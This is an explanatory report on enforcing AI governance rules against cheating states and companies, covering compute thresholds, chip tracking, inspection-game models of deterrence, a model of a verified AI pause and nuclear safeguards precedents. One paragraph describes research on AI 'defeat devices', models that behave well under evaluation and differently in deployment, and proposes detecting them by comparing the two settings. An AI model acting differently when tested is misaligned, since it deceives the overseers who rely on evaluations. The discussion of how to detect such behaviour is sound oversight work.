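# Enforcing AI rules when some parties will cheat: malicious use, evasion and partial compliance

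## What does it mean to plan for cheating?

Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) include laws on how companies test and sell AI models, export controls on the chips that run them, voluntary pledges, and proposed treaties that would cap how large a model anyone may build. To enforce these rules, inspectors look for breaches, governments punish them, and suppliers try to keep the tools for breaking the rules away from people who would misuse them. Some of the states, companies and individuals that a rule covers will still break it, secretly or openly, and others will never accept it. This is called partial defection. Planning for cheating means designing a rule and its enforcement so that they still do some good when this happens.

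How much good partial compliance does depends on the kind of rule. Suppose that ten developers each own a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and all ten promise not to publish it. If one of them publishes, anyone can copy the file, nobody can recall it, and the restraint of the other nine protects no one. Now suppose that ten states hold equal shares of the world's AI chips and promise not to build any model above a certain size. If one state breaks its promise, it has only a tenth of the chips, so a job that would take all the world's chips a month will take that state at least ten months. That gives the other nine a response window, which is the period between the start of a violation and the moment when a response can no longer undo its advantage. There is no such window once a dangerous model has been published. The length of the window also depends heavily on who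 cheats, since a state with half of the chips would need only two months for the same job.

### What inspectors can count

The two promises differ because one concerns a file and the other depends on machines. An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights: a program feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training requires AI chips, which are processors that do very many simple calculations at once. Compute is the computing power these chips supply for training and running models. Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations, and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second. They also express capacity in H100-equivalents, after a widely used chip from the American firm Nvidia.

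A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed treaty proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that most use a similar threshold. The threshold serves as a first filter because more training compute tends to bring more capability, which can bring more risk, though this link is an observed pattern rather than a law of nature.

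The compute threshold above which an agreement bans training largely determines how small a facility inspectors must be able to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set such a threshold, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If it sustains 40 per cent of that, a typical allowance for waiting and for traffic between chips, then 10,000 of them perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They would reach 10^24 in about three days, 10^25 in 29 days and 10^27 in eight years. A thousand chips would need nine and a half months to reach 10^25.

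Detecting cheating is part of verification, which means checking whether a party does what it agreed to do, using evidence that the party cannot easily fake. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, is pessimistic about this because AI development happens in software, people can copy and alter weights, and training can go on in secret. That is a fair description of code, ideas and escaped weights, but the argument is much weaker for chips, which are physical objects from a very narrow supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, and that only three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need. They draw on figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading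 AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a harder search would leave about a million unaccounted for, a small share of the total but still enough, on paper, for a hundred clusters of the size in the example above.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a few sites with 5,000 chips each might together do what once took a single conspicuous building. Model weights instead need security strong enough to keep them inside a data centre that inspectors monitor. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, and still concluded that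 with serious effort states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. They were far less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

A count of chips becomes less useful over time. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a fixed threshold covers less and less of what it was meant to cover. One treaty proposal in the review by Scholefield and colleagues would have states meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, while other researchers would revise it every couple of months.

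### Who defects

Different kinds of cheaters have different motives and ways of hiding what they do, and a measure that stops one kind may have no effect on another.

| Defector | Motive | What it can hide | What others can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state that signs and cheats in secret | An advantage over rivals who keep their word | Undeclared sites and chips; the real use of a declared site | Inspect, gather intelligence, protect whistleblowers; with proof in hand, impose sanctions or drop their own restraint |
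| A state that leaves openly | Freedom of action has come to seem worth more than the agreement, or it suspects others of cheating | Its progress, once the inspectors have gone | Cut off chips and cloud services; fix the price of leaving in advance; prepare defences |
| A state that never joins | It leads the field, or it will not admit inspectors | Whatever its own law lets it keep secret | Limit trade, offer benefits for joining, observe from outside; they can claim no breach of a promise |
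| A company that evades its regulator | Lower costs and an earlier release | Test results, unreleased models, behaviour outside the test | Audit it, fine it, bar it from the market |
| A middleman who breaks export law | Profit on resale | The true buyer and destination of the goods | Prosecute, seize goods, require suppliers to check their customers |
| A criminal or state-backed group that misuses a model | Money, espionage or sabotage | Its identity and purpose; almost everything, if it runs the model on its own machines | Close accounts, share warnings, prosecute where police can reach; elsewhere, protect the likely targets |

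For states that sign, the nuclear record has a precedent of each kind. Iraq ran a covert weapons programme as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on veto powers in AI governance, notes that the exposure of Iraq's programme in 1991 depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, not just on what inspectors measured, and that a state that withdraws faces limited consequences. It adds that states with a veto in the UN Security Council can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions. The last column of the table therefore describes what others can do in law or in principle, but they may be able to do much less against a great power.

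That caveat matters a great deal in AI because the two leading states are also the most likely to stay outside a treaty. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, argues that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept letting outsiders see confidential weights and training processes.

Unlike the others in the table, the misuser may need almost no chips, because using a leading model may take only an account, whereas training one takes a large data centre. If the model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights, the misuser can run and alter it without a supplier who could refuse service.

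### Breaches that are not cheating

Everyone in the table acts on purpose. Strategic non-compliance means breaking or undermining a rule to gain an advantage, but many breaches have more ordinary causes.

One cause of noncompliance is incapacity. A government may promise in good faith to supervise its AI companies and then lack the people and machines to do so. Chatham House reports that regulators mostly cannot test leading models independently and rely on what developers tell them or voluntarily let them see. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which the institute's analysts put at less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. A poorer state that signed a treaty could breach its duty to supervise even if none of its companies had done anything wrong.

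Parties can just as easily disagree in good faith about what a rule means. Scholefield and colleagues record a dispute over whether a compute threshold should count only initial training or also later refinement and use. Under a rule with a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a developer might use 9 × 10^24 FLOP for initial training and 2 × 10^24 for refinement. The developer would be below the limit if only initial training counted, but 10 per cent above it if refinement counted too.

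Some breaches of AI rules may be unintentional. In car regulation, a defeat device is software that recognises an emissions test and cleans the exhaust only while the test lasts. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) extends the idea to AI models that behave well under evaluation and differently in use, and suggests that repeated testing can select for such behaviour without any engineer intending it. The paper's remedy, borrowed from emissions law, is to compare behaviour in the two settings. A regulator who finds a difference has shown that the product is faulty, but still has to establish whether anyone committed fraud.

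The right response to a violation depends on its cause. A government short of staff needs money and training, and a dispute over how to count needs someone with authority to settle it. Penalties suit a party that cheated because it stood to gain. Cheats therefore have reason to claim that they lacked resources or misunderstood the rule. A party's conduct after a complaint is a useful test, because one with something to hide will find it harder to accept a ruling and open its records than one that misread the rule.

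### Four tasks

Enforcement has to prevent access to the means of a violation, detect violations, respond to them, and limit the damage from those that succeed.

Prevention means controlling the supply of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever enough capacity exists to break an agreement, some control regime must cover it. For new chips, this means a record from fabrication through packaging to installation in a monitored building, and a presumption against transferring them anywhere else. If these controls hold, inspectors need to search only for chips that existed before the agreement began. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a similar case for building control mechanisms into all new chips. Older, ungoverned chips would remain in service for a good while, but their share would fall. If the world's stock doubled every year, they would make up an eighth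 of it after three years. This would give partial protection, but the number of old chips would hardly fall, and each improvement in algorithms would let their owners do more with them.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect a treaty to fail first at detection. Most of the measures in the proposals they compared cover chips that inspectors already monitor, and fewer are meant to find unmonitored ones. As the threshold falls, smaller hidden facilities begin to matter, and these look more like ordinary buildings. A lower threshold weakens production controls and the monitoring of known sites much less.

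Their analysis stops when cheating is discovered, and they acknowledge that it leaves open what should happen next. This is a large omission, because a cheat who expects no consequence has little reason to fear discovery. Some responses can be automatic and mild. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes chips that must confirm their compliance at regular intervals and that lose some capability, without shutting down, when they miss a check. A false alarm would therefore do little harm to an innocent owner. The penalty would also have little effect on a state that has managed to disable the mechanism, so in that case other governments have to respond within the response window.

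Limiting the damage covers every measure that works without the offender's cooperation, such as fixing software flaws that an attacker would exploit or warning likely victims. These measures depend on learning about incidents quickly. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the rules of places that regulate AI without hosting a leading developer. They found that the rules often included no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, and no duty to report near misses. They also found that prohibitions address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, which means that enforcers must wait for harm before they can act.

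The right balance between prevention, detection and defence depends on who is cheating. If a state wants to build a huge secret data centre, controlling the supply of chips can do much to prevent this. When a group already has an open-weight model on its own computers, prevention has failed and detection is poor, so most of the protection must come from the defences of its targets.

### The rules at the end of 2026

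Most binding AI rules are national or European. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that operate in the single market to document them for regulators and publish summaries of their training content, or face fines tied to worldwide turnover, as Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* reports. California's SB 53 attaches duties to models above 10^26 operations. Only 22 per cent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are binding, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU requires model developers to have their models evaluated. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips but licenses some sales, including Nvidia's H200, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Voluntary pledges fill some of the gaps. They include the commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit, which *Hardware-Level Governance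 of AI Compute* (2026) classes as self-regulation, and the EU's non-binding code of practice for general-purpose models. A Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights needed five ratifications but had only the EU's by September 2026, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue in September to "exchange views", a phrase from both governments that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Public reporting up to late November 2026 shows no binding international limit on AI development, so evidence on how states cheat on such limits has to come from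 older treaties about other weapons.

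## How likely must detection be to deter cheating?

Inspectors will miss some violations of any rule, but the rule can still deter if they catch enough that cheating isn't worth the risk. In a 1968 essay on crime and punishment, the economist Gary Becker reasoned that an offender compares the gain from an offence with the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. A fine of 100 imposed on one offender in ten gives an expected penalty of 10, and so does a fine of 20 imposed on every second offender. Catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so Becker's reasoning implies few checks and heavy penalties. This assumes that the enforcer can choose the penalty, which is roughly true of a regulator facing a company but much less true of a treaty body facing a great power.

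Inspection games apply the same reasoning to an inspector and an inspected party who each anticipate the other's actions. The field began with studies of arms control in the 1960s (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection Games*, 1995). *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes these games from quality control, where faults arise by accident. In an inspection game, the violator plans around an inspector who has too few resources to check everything.

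The simplest model has one rule and one possible violation. A party gains g if it cheats undetected, loses b if it is caught, and gets zero if it complies. If inspectors detect a violation with probability p, cheating is worth (1 − p)g − pb on average. Complying is therefore the better choice when p is greater than g/(g + b).

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, the threshold is 1/4, so a 25 per cent chance of detection is enough. With a gain of 9 and the same loss, it is 9/12, or 75 per cent. Now suppose an inspection finds only half of violations. In the first case, the inspector has to visit half the time. In the second, even constant visits give only a 50 per cent chance of detection, so cheating is still worthwhile. The inspector would need better instruments, or a penalty that raises the loss to at least 9. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that for many problems of this kind only the ratio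 of gain to loss matters. This helps because a ratio is easier to guess than two separate values.

The gain from cheating changes over time, however. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the research organisation RAND, models actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. Once a leading developer has demonstrated a capability, better hardware and algorithms make it cheaper to reproduce, so more actors have a reason to try. Suppose a capability is worth 10 to some actor and costs 9 to build in secret, for a gain of 1. If the cost later falls to 1, the gain rises to 9, and with the loss on detection still at 3, the required detection probability rises from 25 to 75 per cent. An inspectorate that only just met the first threshold would no longer deter such actors, even though its performance had not changed.

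Among many parties, deterrence is also a matter of degree. Suppose a hundred companies each face a loss of 3 if caught, and their gains from cheating range evenly from 0 to 9. A detection probability of 25 per cent deters the roughly eleven companies with gains below 1. A probability of 50 per cent deters a third of the companies, and 75 per cent deters all of them. The companies with the most to gain are the last to comply, and their violations may well matter most.

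### Why some cheating persists

So far the detection probability has been fixed, but inspectors also choose whether to visit. Suppose a visit costs the inspectorate 1 and always detects any violation, and that the inspectorate loses 12 from an undetected violation and 2 from a detected one. Neither full compliance nor constant inspection can last. If nobody ever cheated, the inspectorate would save money by not visiting, and cheating would then become worthwhile. If inspectors visited every time, nobody would cheat and the visits would be wasted.

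The game has one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone. In it, both sides choose at random. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, inspectors visit 25 per cent of the time, which leaves the other party indifferent between cheating and complying. That party cheats 10 per cent of the time. At this rate, the inspectorate's expected loss is 1 plus a tenth of 2 if it visits, and a tenth of 12 if it does not. Both come to 1.2, so the inspectorate is indifferent too.

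If the penalty triples to 9, the inspected party becomes indifferent between cheating and complying at a detection probability of 1/10, so visits fall from 25 to 10 per cent. Cheating stays at 10 per cent because that rate depends on the inspectorate's costs, which the penalty does not change. The inspectorate is no better off, because losses from the violations it misses cancel out its savings on visits. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves more generally that when inspections run over many periods, each side's mixture of actions depends on the other side's payoffs.

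This result is a problem for anyone who wants to strengthen a rule by raising its penalties, but it holds only under certain conditions. If the inspectorate keeps the fines it collects, a larger fine gives it more reason to visit, and the equilibrium rate of cheating falls. A larger penalty also helps where inspection was previously too weak to deter at all. With a gain of 9, a loss of 3 and visits that catch half of violations, the other party always cheats, but raising the loss above 9 makes deterrence possible.

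The most important exception is an inspector who can commit in advance. Suppose the inspectorate announces that it will visit 26 per cent of the time, and everyone believes it. With a penalty of 3, cheating then brings a loss on average, so a rational party always complies. The inspectorate's own loss falls from 1.2 a round to 0.26, all of it from visits. A heavier penalty now helps too. If it rises to 9, the inspectorate can announce visits at just over 10 per cent and lose only about 0.1 a round. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, find that, under reasonable assumptions, announcing the procedure beforehand also leads the inspected party to comply when inspections can raise false alarms.

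A commitment to inspect has to be credible, and it is hardest to keep when it works, because after several years without a violation a government will ask why it pays for visits that find nothing. *Commitment versus Flexibility*, a paper on enforcement strategy, puts this objection in economic terms, arguing that an authority that commits itself influences the level of compliance directly but spends more than the remaining violations would justify. To make the commitment credible, von Stengel suggests using a random device whose probabilities the other side can verify. A fixed budget can also help. Avenhaus and Krieger leave inspection costs out of the inspectorate's payoff because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works with budgets that its member states have agreed, so it cannot simply decide to skip the visits.

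Even a committed inspector can run out of visits, and in von Stengel's game the inspected party can count them. With three periods, one inspection, a single intended violation and a penalty as large as the gain, the inspector does best to inspect in the first period with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 1/2. If the inspector announces these probabilities, the other party complies while the inspection is still to come and cheats once it has passed. The inspection comes before the last period half the time, so a violation still takes place half the time. An inspectorate with few visits should therefore hold some back, or keep the other side from learning that it has used them up.

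### Detecting a violation in time

For many rules, how soon inspectors find a violation matters as well as whether they find it. The IAEA aims to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection", a phrase Avenhaus and Krieger quote from its documents. They model a cheat whose gain grows with each month before discovery. In one of their examples, inspectors check everything at the end of the year and can also visit once at the end of the first, second or third quarter. The inspectors' best plan is to pick one of these three dates at random, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 respectively. If the cheat responds as well as possible, the expected time to detection is 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months. To deter cheating, the sanction must therefore outweigh five and a half months of illicit gain, rather than the full year it would have to outweigh without the extra visit.

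Inspectors can visit less often if they check more on each visit. For a store with 100 sealed casks of spent nuclear fuel, Avenhaus and Krieger calculate how many seals inspectors must check to keep the expected detection time to six months. A single visit covering 84 seals is enough, while three visits a year require 46 seals each, or 138 in all. The single visit involves fewer checks in total, but they take seven hours, and a one-day visit leaves only two or three hours for checking.

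The abstract of *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines the critical time as the longest inspectors can take to detect an illegal activity if the agreement is to meet its purpose. The response window is similar, but it covers the reaction as well as detection.

### A model of an AI pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026), a working paper by a single economist, builds a response window into a game about AI. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and did not estimate them from data. The results show how the parts of an agreement depend on one another, but they do not predict how long a real treaty would last.

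In this example, two countries, a leader and a follower, agree to stop improving their most capable AI systems while they continue safety research. The example is based on a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a verified pause between the United States and China. Each country can keep to the pause or secretly advance. A country breaks out if it abandons the agreed limits, secretly or openly, to gain a decisive advantage. Survival has a value of 1 and strategic control has a value of 4, which the countries share equally unless one of them breaks out alone. Active development reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

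| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival does not respond | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both advance | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, whether its rival pauses (a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5) or advances (1.0 instead of 0.6). So both advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

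Monitoring gives the other country a chance to react. If it learns of the breakout within the response window, it restarts its own programme, and the cheating country gets 1.0, as in an open race, instead of 3.2. Compared with honest cooperation, an unanswered breakout gains 0.7 and an answered one loses 1.5. The threshold from the simple inspection game is therefore 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32 per cent. At the start of the pause, the response window is 12 months, because a follower that cheated would need that long to catch up with the frozen leader.

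Gan expresses monitoring as a rate of findings per month. If findings arrive at random at a rate of m per month, the chance that none arrives in 12 months is e^(−12m), where e is about 2.718. For this chance to fall to 68 per cent, m must be 0.383/12, or 0.032 findings a month. The first finding would then come after 31 months of cheating on average, long after the 12-month window had closed. The agreement still deters cheating, because a country cannot know in advance that it will go undetected.

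### Deterring is not preventing

With the same numbers, a country that cheated would succeed 68 per cent of the time. This does no harm as long as every government calculates as the model assumes, because none would try. But if a government cheats because it values winning more than the model assumes, or because it misjudges its chances, the other side has less than one chance in three of finding out in time.

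To hold a breakout's chance of success to 10 per cent, the parties would need e^(−12m) = 0.1, which gives m = 2.303/12, or about 0.19 findings a month. This is six times the rate needed for deterrence. In the example, monitoring at rate m costs each country 27m, so this rate would cost 5.2, while the gain from cooperating instead of racing is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. The most that either country would pay for is therefore 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month, and at that rate a breakout still succeeds about half the time. The cost of monitoring would have to fall by more than two-thirds before the two governments would pay for the 10 per cent standard.

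A level of verification that a calculating government will accept can therefore be enough to deter it, but still offer poor protection against a government that is determined to cheat. Anyone who proposes a verification standard should say which of these two aims it serves, because the required effort differs by a factor of six in this example. If the parties can manage only deterrence, they need other protection against a government that isn't deterred, such as defences that are ready before a breakout succeeds.

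### The clock

In Gan's model, the window shrinks during the pause even if both sides comply. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress by learning from the leader's work. As it closes the gap, it has less left to learn, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. Both countries also keep adding chips. In the example, compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research at a given capability every year. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore has more chips to make the same amount of progress.

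| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A country that refuses the agreement gets 1.0 from racing, so it will pay for monitoring only while the last column stays above 1.0. The column no longer does so once the window falls below 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months, which happens at month 18.9. Better monitoring could still deter cheating after that date, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth to either party. The visible gap between the two countries has not changed by then, so it is a poor guide to how much time is left.

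The cost of monitoring affects when cooperation ends more than most other inputs do. At half the cost, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when a breakout could no longer succeed before the planned 36-month pause ends. At double the cost, cooperation never starts. Each month of delay between discovery and response also ends cooperation about four months earlier. If the other country needs one month to restart its programme, cooperation ends at month 14.8 instead of month 18.9, and if it needs two months, cooperation ends at month 10.9. Cooperation would also end at month 10.9 if compute doubled every three months instead of every six.

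Countries that are nearly equal have even less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader but six months behind in capability could catch up in 4.4 months. The agreement needs 6.9 months, so cooperation fails from the start at the baseline monitoring cost and becomes possible only if monitoring gets much cheaper. Treaty terms can also make cooperation last longer. If both countries commit to equal safety research and inspectors verify it, the pause becomes safer and therefore worth more to each side, and in the example cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

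The explanation for the time limit is more robust than the date. Spare chips accumulate during any pause that restricts how chips are used but not how many there are, and a cheater can use them for forbidden work. One remedy that follows from the model is to slow the growth of compute as well as restrict its use, though Gan treats that growth as given and does not test this remedy.

It is more doubtful that a breakout would be decisive. The model assumes that overtaking the frozen frontier gives the follower a lasting prize. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits out the full 36 months overtakes the leader, but the leader then restarts, moves faster, and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. The deterrence problem is as severe as the example suggests only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a state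 can use it to disable its rival.

### A second model and a disagreement about danger

Aarne and Petrie (2025) analyse a similar but simpler agreement in *Part III*, the last of three reports on AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove how their owners use them. They set the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of losing a race at 0. Let w be the value of winning, d the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and s the chance that the first country to cheat wins. Cheating is worse than cooperating if w(1 − d)s is below 1. With w at 1.5 and d at 10 per cent, the agreement is stable as long as s is below 74 per cent. Detection lowers s by limiting the cheat's head start. If detection is very fast, s stays near 50 per cent.

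That leaves a comfortable margin, but only for these values. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, s has to stay below 56 per cent, barely better than even. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this sensitivity. They also state that if d exceeds 1/w, cooperation is stable whatever the cheat's chance of winning, but their inequality requires d to exceed 1 − 1/w. The two conditions agree when w is 2, but when w is 3, d has to exceed two-thirds, not one-third.

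In Aarne and Petrie's model, a more dangerous race always helps an agreement, because it makes cheating less attractive. Gan finds that it can also make an agreement fail. In a variant that uses the underlying scenario's own risks, a race that begins at the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader would rather tolerate a breakout than join such a race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4.

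The difference comes from what each analysis assumes about the victim of cheating. Aarne and Petrie assume that the victim will abandon the agreement once it detects cheating, and they rate defeat as no better than catastrophe, so the victim has nothing to lose by racing. Gan lets the victim choose how to respond and assumes it would still have something worth keeping if it lost. Gan's treatment is more convincing on this point, since Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably prefer defeat by other humans to destruction by AI.

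### Deterring cheats and keeping members

A state can refuse to join a treaty, and many can leave one, so an enforcer cannot raise detection and penalties without limit. In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring sets the limit, but the real limit is probably lower because the model counts only money and staff. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can endanger a state's security. A government may refuse inspections that cost it almost nothing if it fears they would expose its model weights.

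Penalties create the same conflict when enforcers sometimes punish the innocent. Suppose membership in an agreement is worth 2 to a developer after compliance costs, and secret cheating would add 3. Inspectors fine 40 per cent of cheats and, by mistake, 10 per cent of honest members. Cheating raises the chance of a fine by 30 percentage points, so the fine must exceed 10 to deter it. Honest members pay a tenth of the fine on average, so they will leave if it exceeds 20. A fine between 10 and 20 deters cheating without driving honest members out.

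If inspectors catch only 20 per cent of cheats, the fine must exceed 30 to deter cheating, but a fine that large drives honest members out, so no fine can both deter cheats and keep members. If inspectors still catch only 20 per cent but reduce wrongful fines to 2 per cent, any fine between about 17 and 100 does both. Becker's advice to replace costly detection with heavy penalties fails when innocent parties can be penalised and members are free to leave. Accuracy is more valuable in that case because it deters cheats and reassures honest members.

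The leading party needs the most persuasion to join. Aarne and Petrie treat the decision to join like the decision to stay, except that the leader starts with a better chance of winning outside the agreement. They suggest that a leader with an 80 per cent chance might still join. With their example values it narrowly would not, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08. It would join if the risk of catastrophe were 20 per cent instead of 10. They add that the weaker side could offer concessions to close the gap.

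### Known payoffs, rational cheats and true findings

All of these calculations require putting numbers on what governments want, which is hard to do. Avenhaus and Krieger, who have worked on nuclear safeguards for years, write that in many applications analysts can estimate the payoffs "only very roughly or not at all". They recall a dispute at the IAEA over whether one detection probability could stand in for the differing incentives of several states. The American statistician Carl Bennett objected that the agency's administrators were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". The same objection applies to any single detection standard for AI, because a threshold that deters one state may not deter another with more to gain from cheating.

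Small errors in the payoffs can raise the required chance of detection enough to prevent an agreement. If an unanswered breakout is worth 4 instead of 3.2 in Gan's example, the required chance rises from 32 to 50 per cent. The parties would then need 0.058 findings a month, slightly more than the 0.056 they will pay for, so the agreement could not start. Gan reports a similar result for a milder scenario, in which full-speed development carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. Cooperation is then worth so much less that, at the baseline cost of monitoring, it lasts only until month 0.1.

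The assumption of rationality includes several others. Deterrence depends on what the cheat believes the chance of detection to be, rather than the true chance. If a government in Gan's example thinks that its chance of discovery is 20 per cent, it values cheating at 0.8 × 3.2 + 0.2 × 1.0, or 2.76, and will choose it over complying, which is worth 2.5, even if the true chance is 32 per cent. Inspectors therefore gain from revealing some of their capabilities, although a cheat can use the same information to hide better. The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker that cares only about its average payoff. In practice, an agency or a company might cheat without the approval of the government that would bear the penalty.

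Even when parties are rational, whether detection deters cheating depends on what each expects the other to do. Gan notes that mutual racing remains an equilibrium after both countries have accepted monitoring. If each is convinced that the other will cheat, both will cheat, even at a level of detection that would otherwise support cooperation.

Finally, every finding in Gan's model is true, public and undisputed. *Inspector Leadership (2009)*, a chapter from a book on verification, questions whether simple inspection games fit real conflicts, partly because they leave out false alarms, which both sides want to avoid. Real evidence may also be secret or ambiguous, and an accused state will contest it. If only half of the findings persuaded the other government to act, the parties would need twice as many to deter cheating equally well. At the start of the pause, this means 0.064 a month instead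 of 0.032, again more than they would pay for.

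## What happened when states cheated on arms control?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has spent longer looking for cheats on an arms treaty than any other organisation. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, five states may keep nuclear weapons. Every other member promises not to make any and lets the agency monitor its nuclear material. The agency's system of declarations, measurements and inspections, known as nuclear safeguards, concentrates on uranium and plutonium because getting material that can explode is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

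### Putting numbers on timely detection

Inspectors must decide how large a loss of material matters and how soon they must notice it. The IAEA's glossary of nuclear safeguards defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It defines conversion time as the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. Both depend on the material. In uranium, only the scarce form uranium-235 readily sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a state must chemically separate it from the spent fuel before using it.

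| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Usual interval between inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as a pure compound such as an oxide | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside spent reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 12 months |

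The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Even so, monthly inspections are too infrequent for metal, because a state that took plutonium metal the day after one inspection could finish making weapon parts about three weeks before the next. Random inspections reduce this risk. Baker notes that critics also consider the intervals out of date for uranium, because modern plants enrich it much faster than older ones did.

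The agency aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material, because certainty would require far more checks. Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each containing 1 kg of plutonium, and the state empties eight. Inspectors who check 25 cans at random have a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one empty can. Checking 31 raises the chance above 95 per cent, but they would have to check 93 to be certain. The state could instead take 80 grams from every can, which a quick check would miss, so inspectors also measure a few cans very precisely.

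These percentages depend heavily on the significant quantity. Some critics think a state could make a bomb with between an eighth and a half of the official amount. If 4 kg were enough, the state would need to empty only four cans, and checking 25 cans would catch it 69 per cent of the time. If 1 kg were enough, the chance of catching it would be 25 per cent.

### Iraq

These calculations cover only material that a state has declared. As a member of the NPT, Iraq had agreed not to make nuclear weapons or hide nuclear material from inspectors. In the 1980s it built a second, undeclared programme, partly in buildings next to those inspectors visited. Its safeguards agreement followed the standard form for NPT members, which gave the IAEA little power to look beyond declared facilities, so inspectors could do their job well, find the accounts in order and still miss the weapons programme.

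Experts have suggested that the negotiators of the standard agreement left this gap because they expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, thought most states could not build a complete fuel cycle alone, and considered wider access politically unacceptable. Baker warns that the experts give little evidence for these explanations. The expectation about intelligence agencies, at least, proved wrong in Iraq.

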